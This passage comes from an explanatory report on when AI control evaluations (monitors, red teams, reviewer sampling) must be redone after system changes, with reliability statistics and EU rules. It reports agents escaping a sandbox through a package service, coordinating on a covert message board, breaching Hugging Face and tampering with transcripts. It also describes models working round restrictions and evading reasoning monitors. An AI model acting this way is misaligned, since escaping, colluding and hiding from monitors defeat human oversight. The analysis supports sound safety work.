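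A monitor with an edited prompt counts as a new monitor. Engineers can start re-evaluating it by rescoring the stored attempts, which takes only computing time.

### Adding tools and permissions

Suppose the company lets its coding agent send email so that it can ask customers about the bugs they report. None of the red team's 300 attempts used email, so the upper bound of 1% does not cover attempts that do. The red team doesn't yet know what to attempt with the new tool. If it ran more attempts now, it would probably try to email source code to an outsider and might stop there.

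The team has to analyze the hazards before testing. The agent could email a colleague and talk them into approving a change. It could write to an inbox that another agent reads, so the two agents would no longer be isolated from each other. It could also follow instructions contained in customers' replies. Each hazard needs its own test, and some need a new safeguard before testing makes sense. Under IEC 61508, the team would return to its list of hazards for the same reason.

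An email tool also changes what human review achieves. People who review suspicious code before the company releases it can prevent harm, but reviewing an email after the agent has sent it can only detect harm. To prevent harm from emails, the company would have to hold them until somebody had approved them, and would then need to test that new step.

The hazard analysis should include everything the tool can reach. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal OpenAI package service that could go online. They exploited previously unknown flaws in that service to get out of the closed environment, which OpenAI had tested beforehand. OpenAI's September 2026 training guidelines, described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, now recommend red-teaming every service a model could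 reach.

Giving an agent more time, like giving it more permissions, can make an earlier evaluation out of date. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they reached a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round it. Some of its steps looked acceptable individually but added up to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused internal use, added a monitor that follows the whole course of a task, and developed new tests from the failures. If the coding company extends its agent's tasks from an hour to a week, a monitor that judges single actions may be unsuitable, and hour-long attempts will not reveal the problem.

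Simple restrictions are the easiest part to recheck. Lu notes that a network rule can block internet access without any understanding of the agent's plans, and that checking one specific condition is often easier than solving the agent's task. After a change to permissions, a program can try every forbidden action in a few minutes. Passing this test shows only that those actions are blocked, and an agent may find others, as the package service example shows.

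Removing a tool usually needs only this kind of check. OpenAI found that models in training probed their surroundings more when the tools they expected were missing or broken, so removing a tool might lead to more attempts, even though it gives the agent no new way to succeed.

Access also changes when a company moves the same model into a new role. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes separate safety reviews before a model moves from research to employee use and before it moves on to customers. At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are enough for the model's capabilities and access.

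Reviewing change requests won't catch every permissions problem. OpenAI's technical report says that security gaps often arise from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. One team might open a network route for a backup while another gives a service more privileges, and neither change looks dangerous alone. OpenAI's answer is to have AI red teams continuously attack the most important restrictions. A smaller company could run its permission and isolation checks every night, whether or not anyone has filed a change request.

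### Memory and communication between agents

Agents can communicate through anything that one can write to and another can read, so adding memory may also give them a way to communicate. OpenAI reports that this happened among its agents in training before the Hugging Face incident. Agents first wrote notes to shared infrastructure, often as memory for themselves. Other agents found the notes, inferred that other agents were present, and began leaving messages in the same place.

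The first message in the package service dates from May 2026. An internal team saw some of this activity late that month, but the people who dealt with the service when it failed on 4 July did not learn how significant it was. They removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which happened to delete the messages. OpenAI then resumed its tests, and by 8 July the agents had set up their message board again.

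Rebuilding the service changed a shared component. The rebuild restored the service and fixed the known security problems, which might have been enough if the outage had been the only problem. But nobody tested whether agents could still leave messages for one another, because the engineers did not know that agents had been doing so.

METR found that more than 50 agents joined the new board within hours of its first message, and that roughly 1,200 eventually exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents put their own tasks at risk by running experiments to learn something for the group, and together the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

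These counts are approximate. The investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they say those agents were often unreliable. The incident also took place in an unusual setting. The agents involved had reduced safeguards, no behavioural monitors were running, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from a set that no OpenAI model had ever solved. A company therefore can't use the incident to estimate how often its own agents would collude.

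The coding company should first list every place that one agent can write to and another can read, including caches, logs and shared folders. It can then use one agent to leave a harmless marker and check whether another can find it. This catches obvious channels, but to find less obvious ones, a red team of several agents has to try to make contact. OpenAI now does this continuously, using teams of its strongest models to try to reach agents they should be isolated from.

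If the company wants its agents to share memory, an isolation test is pointless because the company no longer assumes the agents are isolated. It has to repeat the control evaluation with a red team whose agents cooperate, since the old evaluation only covered agents working alone. Cooperating agents can divide a harmful job into parts that each look harmless to a monitor scoring one task at a time.

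Even private memory weakens evidence from earlier evaluations, because it lets one agent spread a plan over many days. Lu notes that saved instructions and altered settings can remain after the run that produced them, and advises evaluators to review them before a restart. The baseline configuration should therefore include a record of what was in memory during the test. Clearing the memory between tasks would avoid this problem but would also remove most of the benefit of having memory.

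### Scale of use

Suppose the safeguards miss 1% of harmful attempts and each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others. The chance that the safeguards stop all *k* attempts is 0.99^*k*, so the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99^*k*.

| Harmful attempts | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | about 10% |
| 100 | about 63% |
| 300 | about 95% |

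The last row is also why 300 failed attempts could support the company's limit. If the true miss rate were 1%, a red team making 300 attempts would have had a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI reports some of its red-teaming similarly, counting a model as successful only if it gives no harmful help in any of *n* attacks.

The yearly risk depends on the number of harmful attempts, which the company doesn't know. If one task in a million is a harmful attempt, an agent that does 10,000 tasks a day makes 3 or 4 attempts a year, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 4%. At 100,000 tasks a day, the chance is about 31%. A prompt change could also increase the number of attempts. If it undid the hundredfold reduction that OpenAI measured, one attempt a year would become 100, and the yearly risk would rise from 1% to 63% at the same miss rate.

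Growth can also raise the miss rate itself. If the company's reviewers still read 100 tasks a day when the daily total rises from 10,000 to 100,000, the share they review falls from 1% to 0.1%, even though the software hasn't changed. Reviewers now see an attempt only if it ranks in the top 0.1%. Suppose all 300 of the red team's attempts had ranked in the top 1%, but 60 had ranked below the top 0.1%. Those 60 would now go unread, raising the measured miss rate from zero to 20%. With 36 or 37 attempts a year, some would almost certainly get through.

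For this change, if the company kept the scores from the original test, it can start by applying the new cut-off to them, which takes an afternoon. It also has to check that the additional tasks resemble the old ones, because new customers may bring work that looks more suspicious and pushes harmful attempts down the ranking.

Reviewing 1,000 tasks a day would restore the 1%. But the same reviewers would have a tenth of the time for each task, and new hires might be less skilled than the reviewers in the trial. Either way, the company has to repeat the trial of how well its reviewers spot harmful code, at the new pace or with the new staff.

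### When failures are not independent

Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, because copies of one model tend to produce similar attempts and a monitor tends to repeat its mistakes. In the extreme case, all 100 attempts are identical and the monitor treats them identically, so there is a 1% chance that all of them get through, and otherwise none do. The average number of successes is still one, as with independent attempts. The chance of any success in the year falls from 63% to 1%, but if one attempt succeeds, all 100 do. A company that could survive one act of sabotage but not 100 would be worse off.

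Correlation between attempts also weakens the original test. If the red team's 300 attempts were variations on 10 ideas, they might provide little more evidence than 10 independent attempts. With no successes in 10, the company could be 95% confident only that its miss rate was below about 26%. The baseline record should therefore include the number of different ideas the red team tried as well as the number of attempts.

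Communication between agents also raises the risk, because agents can learn from one another's failures. Suppose that after 50 failed attempts the agents have worked out what the monitor notices, and its miss rate rises from 1% to 5% for the next 50. The chance of at least one success in all 100 attempts is then about 95%, compared with 63% if they had learned nothing. In the Hugging Face incident, methods spread between agents through the message board, so an agent that arrived late could use what others had already found.

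The company can also learn from failed attempts. If it stops all its agents the first time it catches an attempt, they can succeed only if their first attempt gets through, which has a 1% chance however many attempts they had planned. This is a strong argument against reading too much into the 63%, but it holds only if the company reacts before the next attempt. If thousands of tasks run at once and people don't read the flagged ones until the next morning, many attempts could be under way by then.

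The baseline configuration should therefore include reaction time. At OpenAI, urgent alerts usually reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes, but false alarms limit how widely the company can use them. Diario TI reports that only alerts from the most advanced training runs can wake somebody at night, and that OpenAI has switched off such alerts for internal coding traffic. Turning off night-time alerts would not change a company's miss rate, but it would let its agents make more attempts before anybody intervened. To retest, the company could plant a harmful task at three in the morning and time the response.

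### What a replay can show

In a replay, engineers feed the records of a past incident to a new monitor and see when it raises an alarm. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reported such a test of its expanded monitoring. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their closed environment, and more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI believes the alert would have given its staff "time to interrupt the activity", according to a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

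The result shows that the monitors detect this kind of behaviour, that the alarm passes through all the layers to a person, and roughly how long this takes. The replay is also a good regression test, because any later version of the monitor should pass it.

It is harder to say how much of the improvement comes from better monitors. OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour had not been running on the July tests, so switching on the old ones might have helped a great deal. In August, OpenAI had already estimated that the monitors it was using by then would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. A replay with July's monitors would separate the effect of wider coverage from that of better detection.

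For its August analysis, OpenAI had deliberately improved its monitor's ability to find the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. If the October system benefited from that work, the replay partly tested it on material its designers had already studied. Because the agents shared a message board, the incident is also closer to one case than to 1,200 independent ones, so it can't be used to estimate a miss rate. OpenAI did not publish detection rates.

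A replay's reliability also depends on how complete and accurate its records are. METR says that its data missed a small fraction of the activity, and that agents had made small alterations to roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors read. Its later training guidelines recommend storing transcripts where nobody can change them, which would help settle future questions about tampering.

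None of this would matter much if the company only wanted to compare two monitors on the same model. It matters for a newer model because the agents' actions in a replay are fixed, so the replay can't show how that model would react to an alarm, try another route or choose what to write in its reasoning.

Differences between OpenAI's models suggest that a monitor could pass the October replay perfectly and still miss most of what a newer model did. The agents in the July incident often wrote openly about what they were doing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. According to Forkast, when testers told models to evade oversight, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly all of the attempts by Astra's predecessor but under 11% of Astra's. A newer version, out by November, is better than GPT-6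 Astra at evading such monitors in some tests, according to an OpenAI finding quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. These tests instructed the models to hide, and OpenAI's full system also reads the agents' actions, so its miss rate is probably much lower than these figures suggest.

Other tests let a model take new actions. Before restoring access to its long-running model, OpenAI recreated some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran it again with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. Because the model did not necessarily repeat the same misbehaviour, this test is less exact than replaying logs but more like real use.

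A company can also test a newer model by having it continue recorded work. OpenAI has different models continue a past session from the same point while another model simulates the tools' responses. In one such simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in the simulated responses can reveal that the setting is artificial. Fewer flags could also mean that Astra's misbehaviour was harder to detect.

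OpenAI has also built a new test from the circumstances of the Hugging Face incident. Without its usual safeguards, Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases and Astra in none. This is encouraging evidence about how Astra behaves when nobody asks it to cause harm, but it doesn't show whether the monitors would catch Astra if it did cause harm. Testing that still requires a red team to make new attempts using the new model's abilities.

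Live incidents avoid the problem of artificial settings. In September 2026, a model in training found a way to reach the internet from an environment that should have been closed. OpenAI's monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. This is better evidence than the replay because the incident was new to the monitors. But it is a single success, and OpenAI could report it only because the monitors had worked.

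### Which changes need which tests

The table lists the smallest retest that would be enough for each change at the coding company, if nothing else changes and the test finds no problem.

| Change | Assumptions affected | Least sufficient retest |
|---|---|---|
| New monitor, or new prompt for the monitor | The monitor is competent and not working against the company | Both monitors on stored attempts mixed into normal work, then new attempts of each serious kind |
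| New score scale | Thresholds still select the harmful tasks | Both monitors on the same tasks, with a new threshold checked against harmful attempts |
| Change to logs or data feeds | The monitor sees what it saw in the test | Count of tasks that reach the monitor complete |
| New prompt for the agent | The agent's work is as easy to monitor as before | Comparison on ordinary tasks and a small batch of new attempts |
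| New tool or permission | The test covered every serious kind of harm | New hazard analysis, then new attempts for each added hazard |
| Tool or permission removed | The remaining restrictions still hold | Automatic check of forbidden actions |
| Much longer tasks | The test tasks resemble real ones, and the monitor can judge a whole task | New attempts of the new length |
| Private memory that lasts between tasks | Each task can be judged separately | Isolation test and attempts spread over several tasks |
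| Shared memory or messages | Agents are isolated from one another | Full control evaluation with cooperating agents |
| More tasks, same number reviewed | Reviewers see the same share of the work | Recalculation from stored scores, and a check that new tasks resemble old ones |
| More reviews per person, or new reviewers | Reviewers are as capable as in the test | New trial of the reviewers at the new pace |
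| Slower response to alerts | The company stops an attack before many more attempts | Timed response to planted tasks, including at night |

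## How much old evidence can count for the changed system

Many of those retests require new red-team attempts, and the number the company needs depends on how much the old attempts still count as evidence about the changed system. Engineers who assess nuclear shutdown systems face the same problem when a plant replaces its software. Their calculations give definite answers, but only under conditions that control evaluations often don't meet.

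### Starting from nothing

Suppose first that the company gives the old evidence no credit. If the miss rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that the safeguards stop all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If none of 300 attempts gets through, the bound is 0.99%. A limit of 1% requires at least 299 attempts with no successes, and a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this formula to eight sets of test prompts. Seven are large enough to support a limit of 1%, and none is large enough for 0.1%. One of the sets has 313 prompts, and a model that gave harmful answers 0.1% of the time would have a 73% chance of giving none on that set.

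A test that allows no misses also rejects many good systems. If the true miss rate of the company's system were 0.2%, a fifth of the limit, the system would still fail the 299-attempt test almost half the time. The company can reduce this risk by allowing one or two misses and making more attempts. Passing the test in any row below supports the 1% limit with 95% confidence.

| Attempts allowed to get through | Attempts needed | Chance of passing if the true miss rate is 0.2% |
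|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 76% |
| 2 | 628 | 87% |

The company has to choose a row before it starts testing. If it plans 299 attempts and adds another 174 only if one of them gets through, a system with a true miss rate of 1% will pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

When engineers repair the monitor after a failure, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the count and assume the repair changed nothing than to start again with 299 attempts. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite earlier work showing this. In one of their examples, the software needs 4,602 tests if none fail, or 9,229 in total if one does. The coding company would need 473 attempts in total instead of 299 new ones. The caution is useful because a bad repair can introduce a new fault of any severity, though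 it may seem harsh when the repair is good.

### When the new version is probably no worse

Suppose the company replaces its monitor, knows that the old system's miss rate was 1%, and is 90% confident that the new system is no worse. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows how much confidence in the new system these two beliefs can support.

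Assessors can use conservative Bayesian inference to weigh the old evidence. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it as test results come in. Few people can justify a complete prior, so in the conservative version assessors state only the beliefs they can defend and then calculate the worst result consistent with those beliefs.

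Let *p* be the old failure probability and *c* the confidence that the new one is no higher. In the worst case, "no worse" means exactly as bad, so with probability *c* the new system fails at rate *p*. Nothing limits how bad the system could be otherwise, so with probability 1 − *c* it fails every time. The expected failure probability can therefore be as high as

*cp* + (1 − *c*) = 1 − (1 − *p*)*c*

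With *p* = 1%, this is 10.9% for 90% confidence and 2.0% for 99% confidence. Most of the 10.9% comes from the company's 10% doubt.

New tests quickly reduce that doubt, because a system that misses everything would fail on the first attempt. After *n* clean tests, the worst prior puts probability *c* on *p* and the rest on some higher rate *z*. By Bayes' rule, the expected failure probability *E* is

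*E* = [*cp*(1 − *p*)^*n* + (1 − *c*)*z*(1 − *z*)^*n*] / [*c*(1 − *p*)^*n* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *z*)^*n*]

The worst *z* is high enough to raise *E* substantially but low enough that a system with that miss rate has a fair chance of passing every test. Littlewood and colleagues show that this *z* equals (1 + *nE*)/(*n* + 1). With *c* = 90% and 50 clean tests, *z* is about 3.0% and *E* is about 1.08%. A system with a miss rate of 3.0% would pass all 50 tests about 22% of the time, compared with 61% for a system with a miss rate of 1%. The same equations reproduce the paper's result that *E* is 0.513% after 10 clean tests, given 90% confidence in the replacement and 99% confidence that the old system's failure probability is at most 0.1%.

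The table shows the worst-case expected miss rate for the company, with the old rate at 1%.

| Confidence that the new system is no worse | No new tests | 10 clean | 50 clean | 300 clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.5% | 3.59% | 1.54% | 1.09% |
| 90% | 10.9% | 1.37% | 1.08% | 1.01% |
| 99% | 1.99% | 1.03% | 1.01% | 1.00% |

After 50 tests, it makes little difference whether the company began with 50% or 99% confidence. But no number of tests brings the figure below 1%, because "no worse than the old system" gives no reason to think the new one is better. The figure can fall further only if the old system might have been much better than 1%, or even flawless. That is possible for a simple rule that blocks writes to a database, but hard to believe of a monitor that is a trained network.

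These figures are averages, but the company's limit requires 95% confidence, which has a different worst case. In that case, the new system's miss rate is either exactly 1% or very slightly above it. Clean tests cannot distinguish these two rates, so the company's confidence that it meets the limit stays at 90% no matter how many it runs. Salako and Muhammad note more generally that a prior may be conservative for one claim but not for another.

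The old evidence counts for more if the old system had some safety margin. If the company knew that the old miss rate was 0.5%, the same method would require 149 clean attempts to reach 95% confidence that the 1% limit is met, half the usual 299. But the company would know the old rate only from testing. If it were 95% sure that the rate was at most 0.5%, it would need 241 clean attempts, about a fifth fewer than 299. Reaching that confidence would have taken 598 clean attempts in the original evaluation.

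### Borrowing the old system's record

Suppose an assessor is certain that the new system is at least as good as the old one. Littlewood and colleagues prove that it is optimistic to reuse the distribution of beliefs about the old system's failure rate as the prior for the new system, even though this seems cautious because it gives the new system no credit for being better.

For example, suppose the old system's miss rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%. If the company uses this as its prior for the new system, 50 clean tests almost rule out the 10%, and the expected miss rate falls to 0.15%. But suppose the new system's miss rate is 2% instead of 10% in the bad case and unchanged in the good case, so it is never worse than the old system. A system with a 2% miss rate passes all 50 tests more than a third of the time, so clean tests leave that possibility open, and the expected miss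 rate is 0.63%. This estimate is higher because the improvement makes the bad case harder for the tests to detect.

The difference grows as more tests are run. In one of the paper's examples, the worst-case expected failure probability after 100,000 tests without a failure is about 2.6 in 100,000, while the shortcut gives about 1 in 100,000.

### Where the confidence comes from

The figure of 90% still needs a justification. Regulators often rely on claims of this kind, as in the US rule that a new medical device be "substantially equivalent" to an existing one, or the EU's idea of a similarly safe AI model. But Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case where anyone had stated the confidence as a number. For a repair of a known fault, they suggest 50% as a cautious value, because programmers succeed more often than they make things worse. Even that may be too high for very mature software.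 *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites large systems in which the next fix had become as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

A record of earlier updates can give some confidence in the next one. If a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n* and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds again at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After nine updates that made nothing worse, the company could be about 91% confident in the tenth, but 99% confidence would take 98 such updates. The company would also need to know that each earlier update had made nothing worse and that the next one was of the same kind. Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

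If the company instead replaces the coding model, the safeguards stay the same but the attempts they have to stop may change. Littlewood and colleagues say their results also apply here, with *c* as the confidence that the new environment is no more demanding than the old one. A more capable model will usually make it more demanding. If the company's confidence is only 10%, the worst-case expected miss rate before new tests is about 90%, and the old result counts for almost nothing.

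### Comparison within a margin

The company could instead use the test Lee and colleagues describe to show that any decline is smaller than a fixed margin, say half a percentage point for each update. Drug researchers call this kind of comparison a non-inferiority trial.

This takes far more testing than people might expect. If both versions really miss 1% of attempts, and the company wants an 80% chance of demonstrating the margin with 95% confidence, the usual approximation for the number of attempts on each version is

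(1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.005² ≈ 4,900

That is about 16 times as many as the 1% limit requires. Scoring the same attempts with both monitors reduces the number needed, to about 1,200 if the monitors disagree on only 0.5% of attempts. Developers will be tempted to choose a wider margin instead. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* notes that drug trials may use wide margins to avoid the time and cost of very large trials.

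Small increases in the miss rate can also add up when each update is compared only with the version before it, a problem drug researchers call bio-creep. If each update may be half a percentage point worse than the last, the first can raise the miss rate from 1% to 1.5%, the second to 2%, and the tenth to 6%, even though every update passes its test.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated how repeated approvals can erode the performance of diagnostic software. A hypothetical manufacturer kept proposing models that were slightly worse at either detecting disease or clearing healthy patients, and better at the other by an even smaller amount. The policy tolerated a decline of up to 5 percentage points in each comparison. When it compared each proposal with the latest approved version, the share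 of sick patients detected fell from about 79% to 72%, and the share of healthy patients cleared fell by almost as much. When it compared each proposal with the original version, both shares stayed at about 78%.

If the coding company compared every update with the original, the total decline could not exceed half a point, but a miss rate of 1.5% would still break the company's absolute limit. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, similarly recommends basing margins partly on the older drug's original trials against placebo.

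A fixed baseline allows later gains to be lost. If the company's fourth update cut the miss rate to 0.2%, the fifth could raise it to 1.5% and still pass. In another of the simulations, where the models first improved and then alternately declined and improved, comparing each proposal with the original approved 43 versions on average and ended at about 75% on both measures. Comparing each proposal with every approved version ended at about 80%. However, that stricter approach approves good updates more slowly. Feng and colleagues also say that the two methods of this kind they designed cannot control errors indefinitely without a large sacrifice in performance. They suggest a thorough expert review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between, as one possible solution.

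The chance that a bad version passes by luck also grows as more versions are tested. If ten successive versions all had miss rates just above the limit, and each had a 5% chance of wrongly passing its own test, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 40%. To keep the total risk at 5%, the company could allow only a 0.5% chance per test, which raises the number of clean attempts each test requires from 299 to 528.

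Reusing the same stored attempts is worse, because engineers learn from each result and may fit the monitor to the test. Some statistical corrections allow a limited amount of reuse. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) describes one that reports results only in coarse steps, so that developers learn less from each test, and requires stronger evidence as the number of modifications grows. The paper's own version also accounts for how similar successive modifications are, and approves substantially more of the good ones. Such corrections guard against fitting the monitor to the test, but they don't help when the stored attempts are out of date.

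A comparison can also succeed because the test is poor. *Through the looking glass* explains that a trial unable to distinguish an effective drug from an ineffective one will tend to find no difference, and so may declare the new drug non-inferior. Similarly, if a weak red team gets nothing past either monitor, the company concludes that the new one is no worse. Mistakes in running the test can also hide a difference. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of patients switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. At the coding company, a routing error that sent a tenth of the attempts to the wrong monitor would similarly make the two monitors' results look more alike.

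Drug researchers can sometimes add a placebo group to check that their trial would detect a real difference. The company can run a similar check more easily, by having the red team make some of its attempts against a deliberately weakened monitor. If the red team does no better against the weakened monitor, its failure against the new one is very little evidence that the new one works.

### When attempts resemble one another

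All these sample sizes assume independent attempts. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, drop that assumption by adding a second number to the failure probability *p*. This is λ, the chance that one failure is followed by another. If λ equals *p*, the tests are independent. If λ is higher, failures come in clusters and so do successes. The chance of *n* clean tests becomes

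(1 − *p*) × [1 − (1 − λ)*p*/(1 − *p*)]^(*n* − 1)

The table applies this formula to a true miss rate of 1%.

| Chance that one failure follows another | Chance of 300 clean attempts | Clean attempts needed for the 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 5% | 299 |
| 50% | 22% | about 590 |
| 90% | 73% | about 2,960 |
| 100% | 99% | No number is enough |

A red team that runs hundreds of variations on one idea could come close to the last row.

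Assessors rarely know λ, but they can include their doubts about independence in the calculation. When Salako and Zhao allowed a 5% chance that the tests were positively correlated, confidence in the system rose at first as clean tests accumulated, then peaked and eventually fell towards zero. It fell because a long run of clean tests can be more likely if the tests are correlated than if they are independent, even when the independent tests have a lower miss rate. Suppose the company is 95% sure that its attempts are independent and the true miss rate is 0.1%. It gives the other 5% to the possibility that the miss rate is 2% and all the tests turn out the same way. In the first case, the system has about a 74% chance of stopping 300 attempts in a row, but only a 5% chance of stopping 3,000. In the second, it has a 98% chance of stopping them all, however many there are. The company's confidence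 in the first case therefore falls to about 93% after 300 clean attempts and 49% after 3,000. This example leaves out bad systems whose tests really are independent, and ruling those out causes the initial rise in Salako and Zhao's results.

At that point the company should look for a flaw in the test. Salako and Zhao mention tests that are too easy and failures that nobody detects. Their later paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extends the method to tests with some failures. A perfect record can give less confidence than a record with a few failures, because the failures are evidence against the idea that every test turns out the same way. Clustered failures require much more additional testing than the same number of isolated ones.

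Independence matters just as much when safeguards back each other up. Suppose the company runs two monitors, an attempt gets through only if both miss it, and each monitor stopped all 300 attempts in its own separate test. The upper bound on each monitor's miss rate is then about 1%, and multiplying the two bounds gives 0.01%. But multiplying assumes that the monitors fail independently, and two monitors often miss the same things. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes a bound that does not assume independence. It divides the natural logarithm of 20 by the total number of tests across the components that would all have to fail. Here that total is 600, so the bound is 0.5%, about 50 times the 0.01% figure.

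Published results often lack the information needed for any of these calculations. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results reported by AI developers. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task. An Anthropic result counted tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each, and a Gemini report used 5 to 30 attempts, depending on difficulty. None of these counts can be used as *n* in the zero-failure formula. When a result is reported as 0% with neither a total nor a rounding rule, some attempts may still have succeeded.

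The formulas also assume that the failure probability stays constant during the test. Updating the monitor halfway through breaks this assumption, and so can changing a setting. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) repeated 90 prompts to get 9,000 answers from each model and varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Three models were broadly stable, but the failure rate of GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, fell noticeably as the temperature rose. If the company tested at one temperature and deployed at another, its 300 attempts would come from a different system than the one it deployed.

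### When a red team chooses the attempts

Reliability engineers draw their test cases at random, so that each kind of input comes up as often as in real use. A red team instead looks for attempts that will work. A hostile model would do the same, so the tests have no fixed frequency of inputs to match.

A single successful attempt still proves that the safeguards have a gap, however the red team found it. The zero-failure bound still applies to how often this red team would succeed if it continued in the same way. If the red team's attempts are at least as good as the model's, the bound also holds for the model and is probably pessimistic. As in the example of hidden flaws and leaks, the company needs a separate bound for each kind of attempt the model might concentrate on.

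The company can also still measure drift from the original evaluation, but it should keep the original system as its baseline, not just the original score. Red teams improve with practice, so a version that let through none of 300 attempts in January might let through six in December without having changed. If the company has kept a working copy of the original, it can run the December attempts against both versions and distinguish the effect of a better red team from that of worse safeguards.

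The starting formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)*c*, also holds as long as *p* and *c* refer to the attempts a hostile model would choose. A high *c* is then harder to justify, because the new monitor must be no worse against whichever kind of attempt the model would pick.

The benefit of new clean tests is much less secure. The fall from 10.9% to 1.1% depends on bad safeguards failing in tests as often as they would in use. That may not hold if the red team is weak, or if it relies on an untrusted model that behaves well when it recognises a test. Suppose 2 of the company's 10 points of doubt concern weaknesses that its red team could never find but the model would exploit every time. After 50 clean attempts, the worst-case expected miss rate is then about 4.5% instead of 1.1%. More clean attempts of the same kind cannot remove those 2 points of doubt, so the company would have to change the red team,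 for instance by bringing in outsiders or checking whether the team can find planted flaws.

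## What rules require after a frontier model changes

Rules for frontier AI models govern when a developer has to reassess its model and whom it has to tell, but they do not set a number of red-team attempts for a changed system. The EU has the most detailed rules, and three US states have shorter ones. Medical device regulators can approve changes in advance, an approach AI developers could borrow.

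### The EU Code of Practice

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which include people losing control of a model. A code of practice describes one way to comply. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signing the Code is voluntary, and the signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not listed as a signatory. Developers who don't sign must comply with the Act in another way. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says enforcement starts on 2 August 2026, when the Commission can demand information or recall a model.

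The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant text and includes a statement by the experts who led the drafting. They assumed the chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. The coding company in the invented example would not be one of them if it buys its model from a developer. To see how the chapter works, suppose instead that it trained the model itself, sells access to it in the EU and has signed the Code.

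By the time the model goes on the market, the company must give the EU's AI Office a Model Report that explains why the risks are acceptable. Measure 7.2 requires the report to include the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. If the justification relies on the 300 red-team attempts, the company can work out these conditions from the assumptions behind the test:

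- A new version of the model does harm unnoticed more often than the red team can.
- The model's reasoning becomes less useful to the monitor.
- Agents find a way to exchange messages.
- People review less than 1% of tasks.

Measure 7.6 requires the company to update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its justification, such as one of the listed conditions coming about. Other examples include further training, access to more tools, more computing power for each answer, and changes in how people use the model or build it into other systems. A serious incident or near miss involving a similar model, even at another developer, can also trigger an update. A discovery that earlier tests were a poor guide to real use, for instance because the model had recognised them, can too.

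*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out two levels of assessment in Measure 1.2. Throughout a model's life, developers run lighter evaluations, such as automated benchmarks, at trigger points they have chosen in advance. A trigger point might be a date, an amount of training or a new tool. In a full assessment, the developer identifies the risks, analyses each one, decides whether they are acceptable and, if they are not, adds safeguards and starts again. The developer must do a full assessment before the model's first release and whenever it has to update its Model Report. It can also choose to do one based on the results of a lighter evaluation.

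Like the capability trigger discussed earlier, this one has the weakness that a hostile model could underperform in the lighter evaluation. The Code makes this easier because it requires developers to use techniques that reduce the chance of a model deceiving its testers in full assessments, but not in the lighter evaluations. However, a material change to the model also triggers a full assessment, whatever the model's benchmark scores.

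Developers doing a full assessment don't have to repeat the parts of earlier assessments that are "still appropriate". They would need something like the evidence register to identify those parts. The Code requires a changelog for each updated report, but not a record of which evidence depends on which component.

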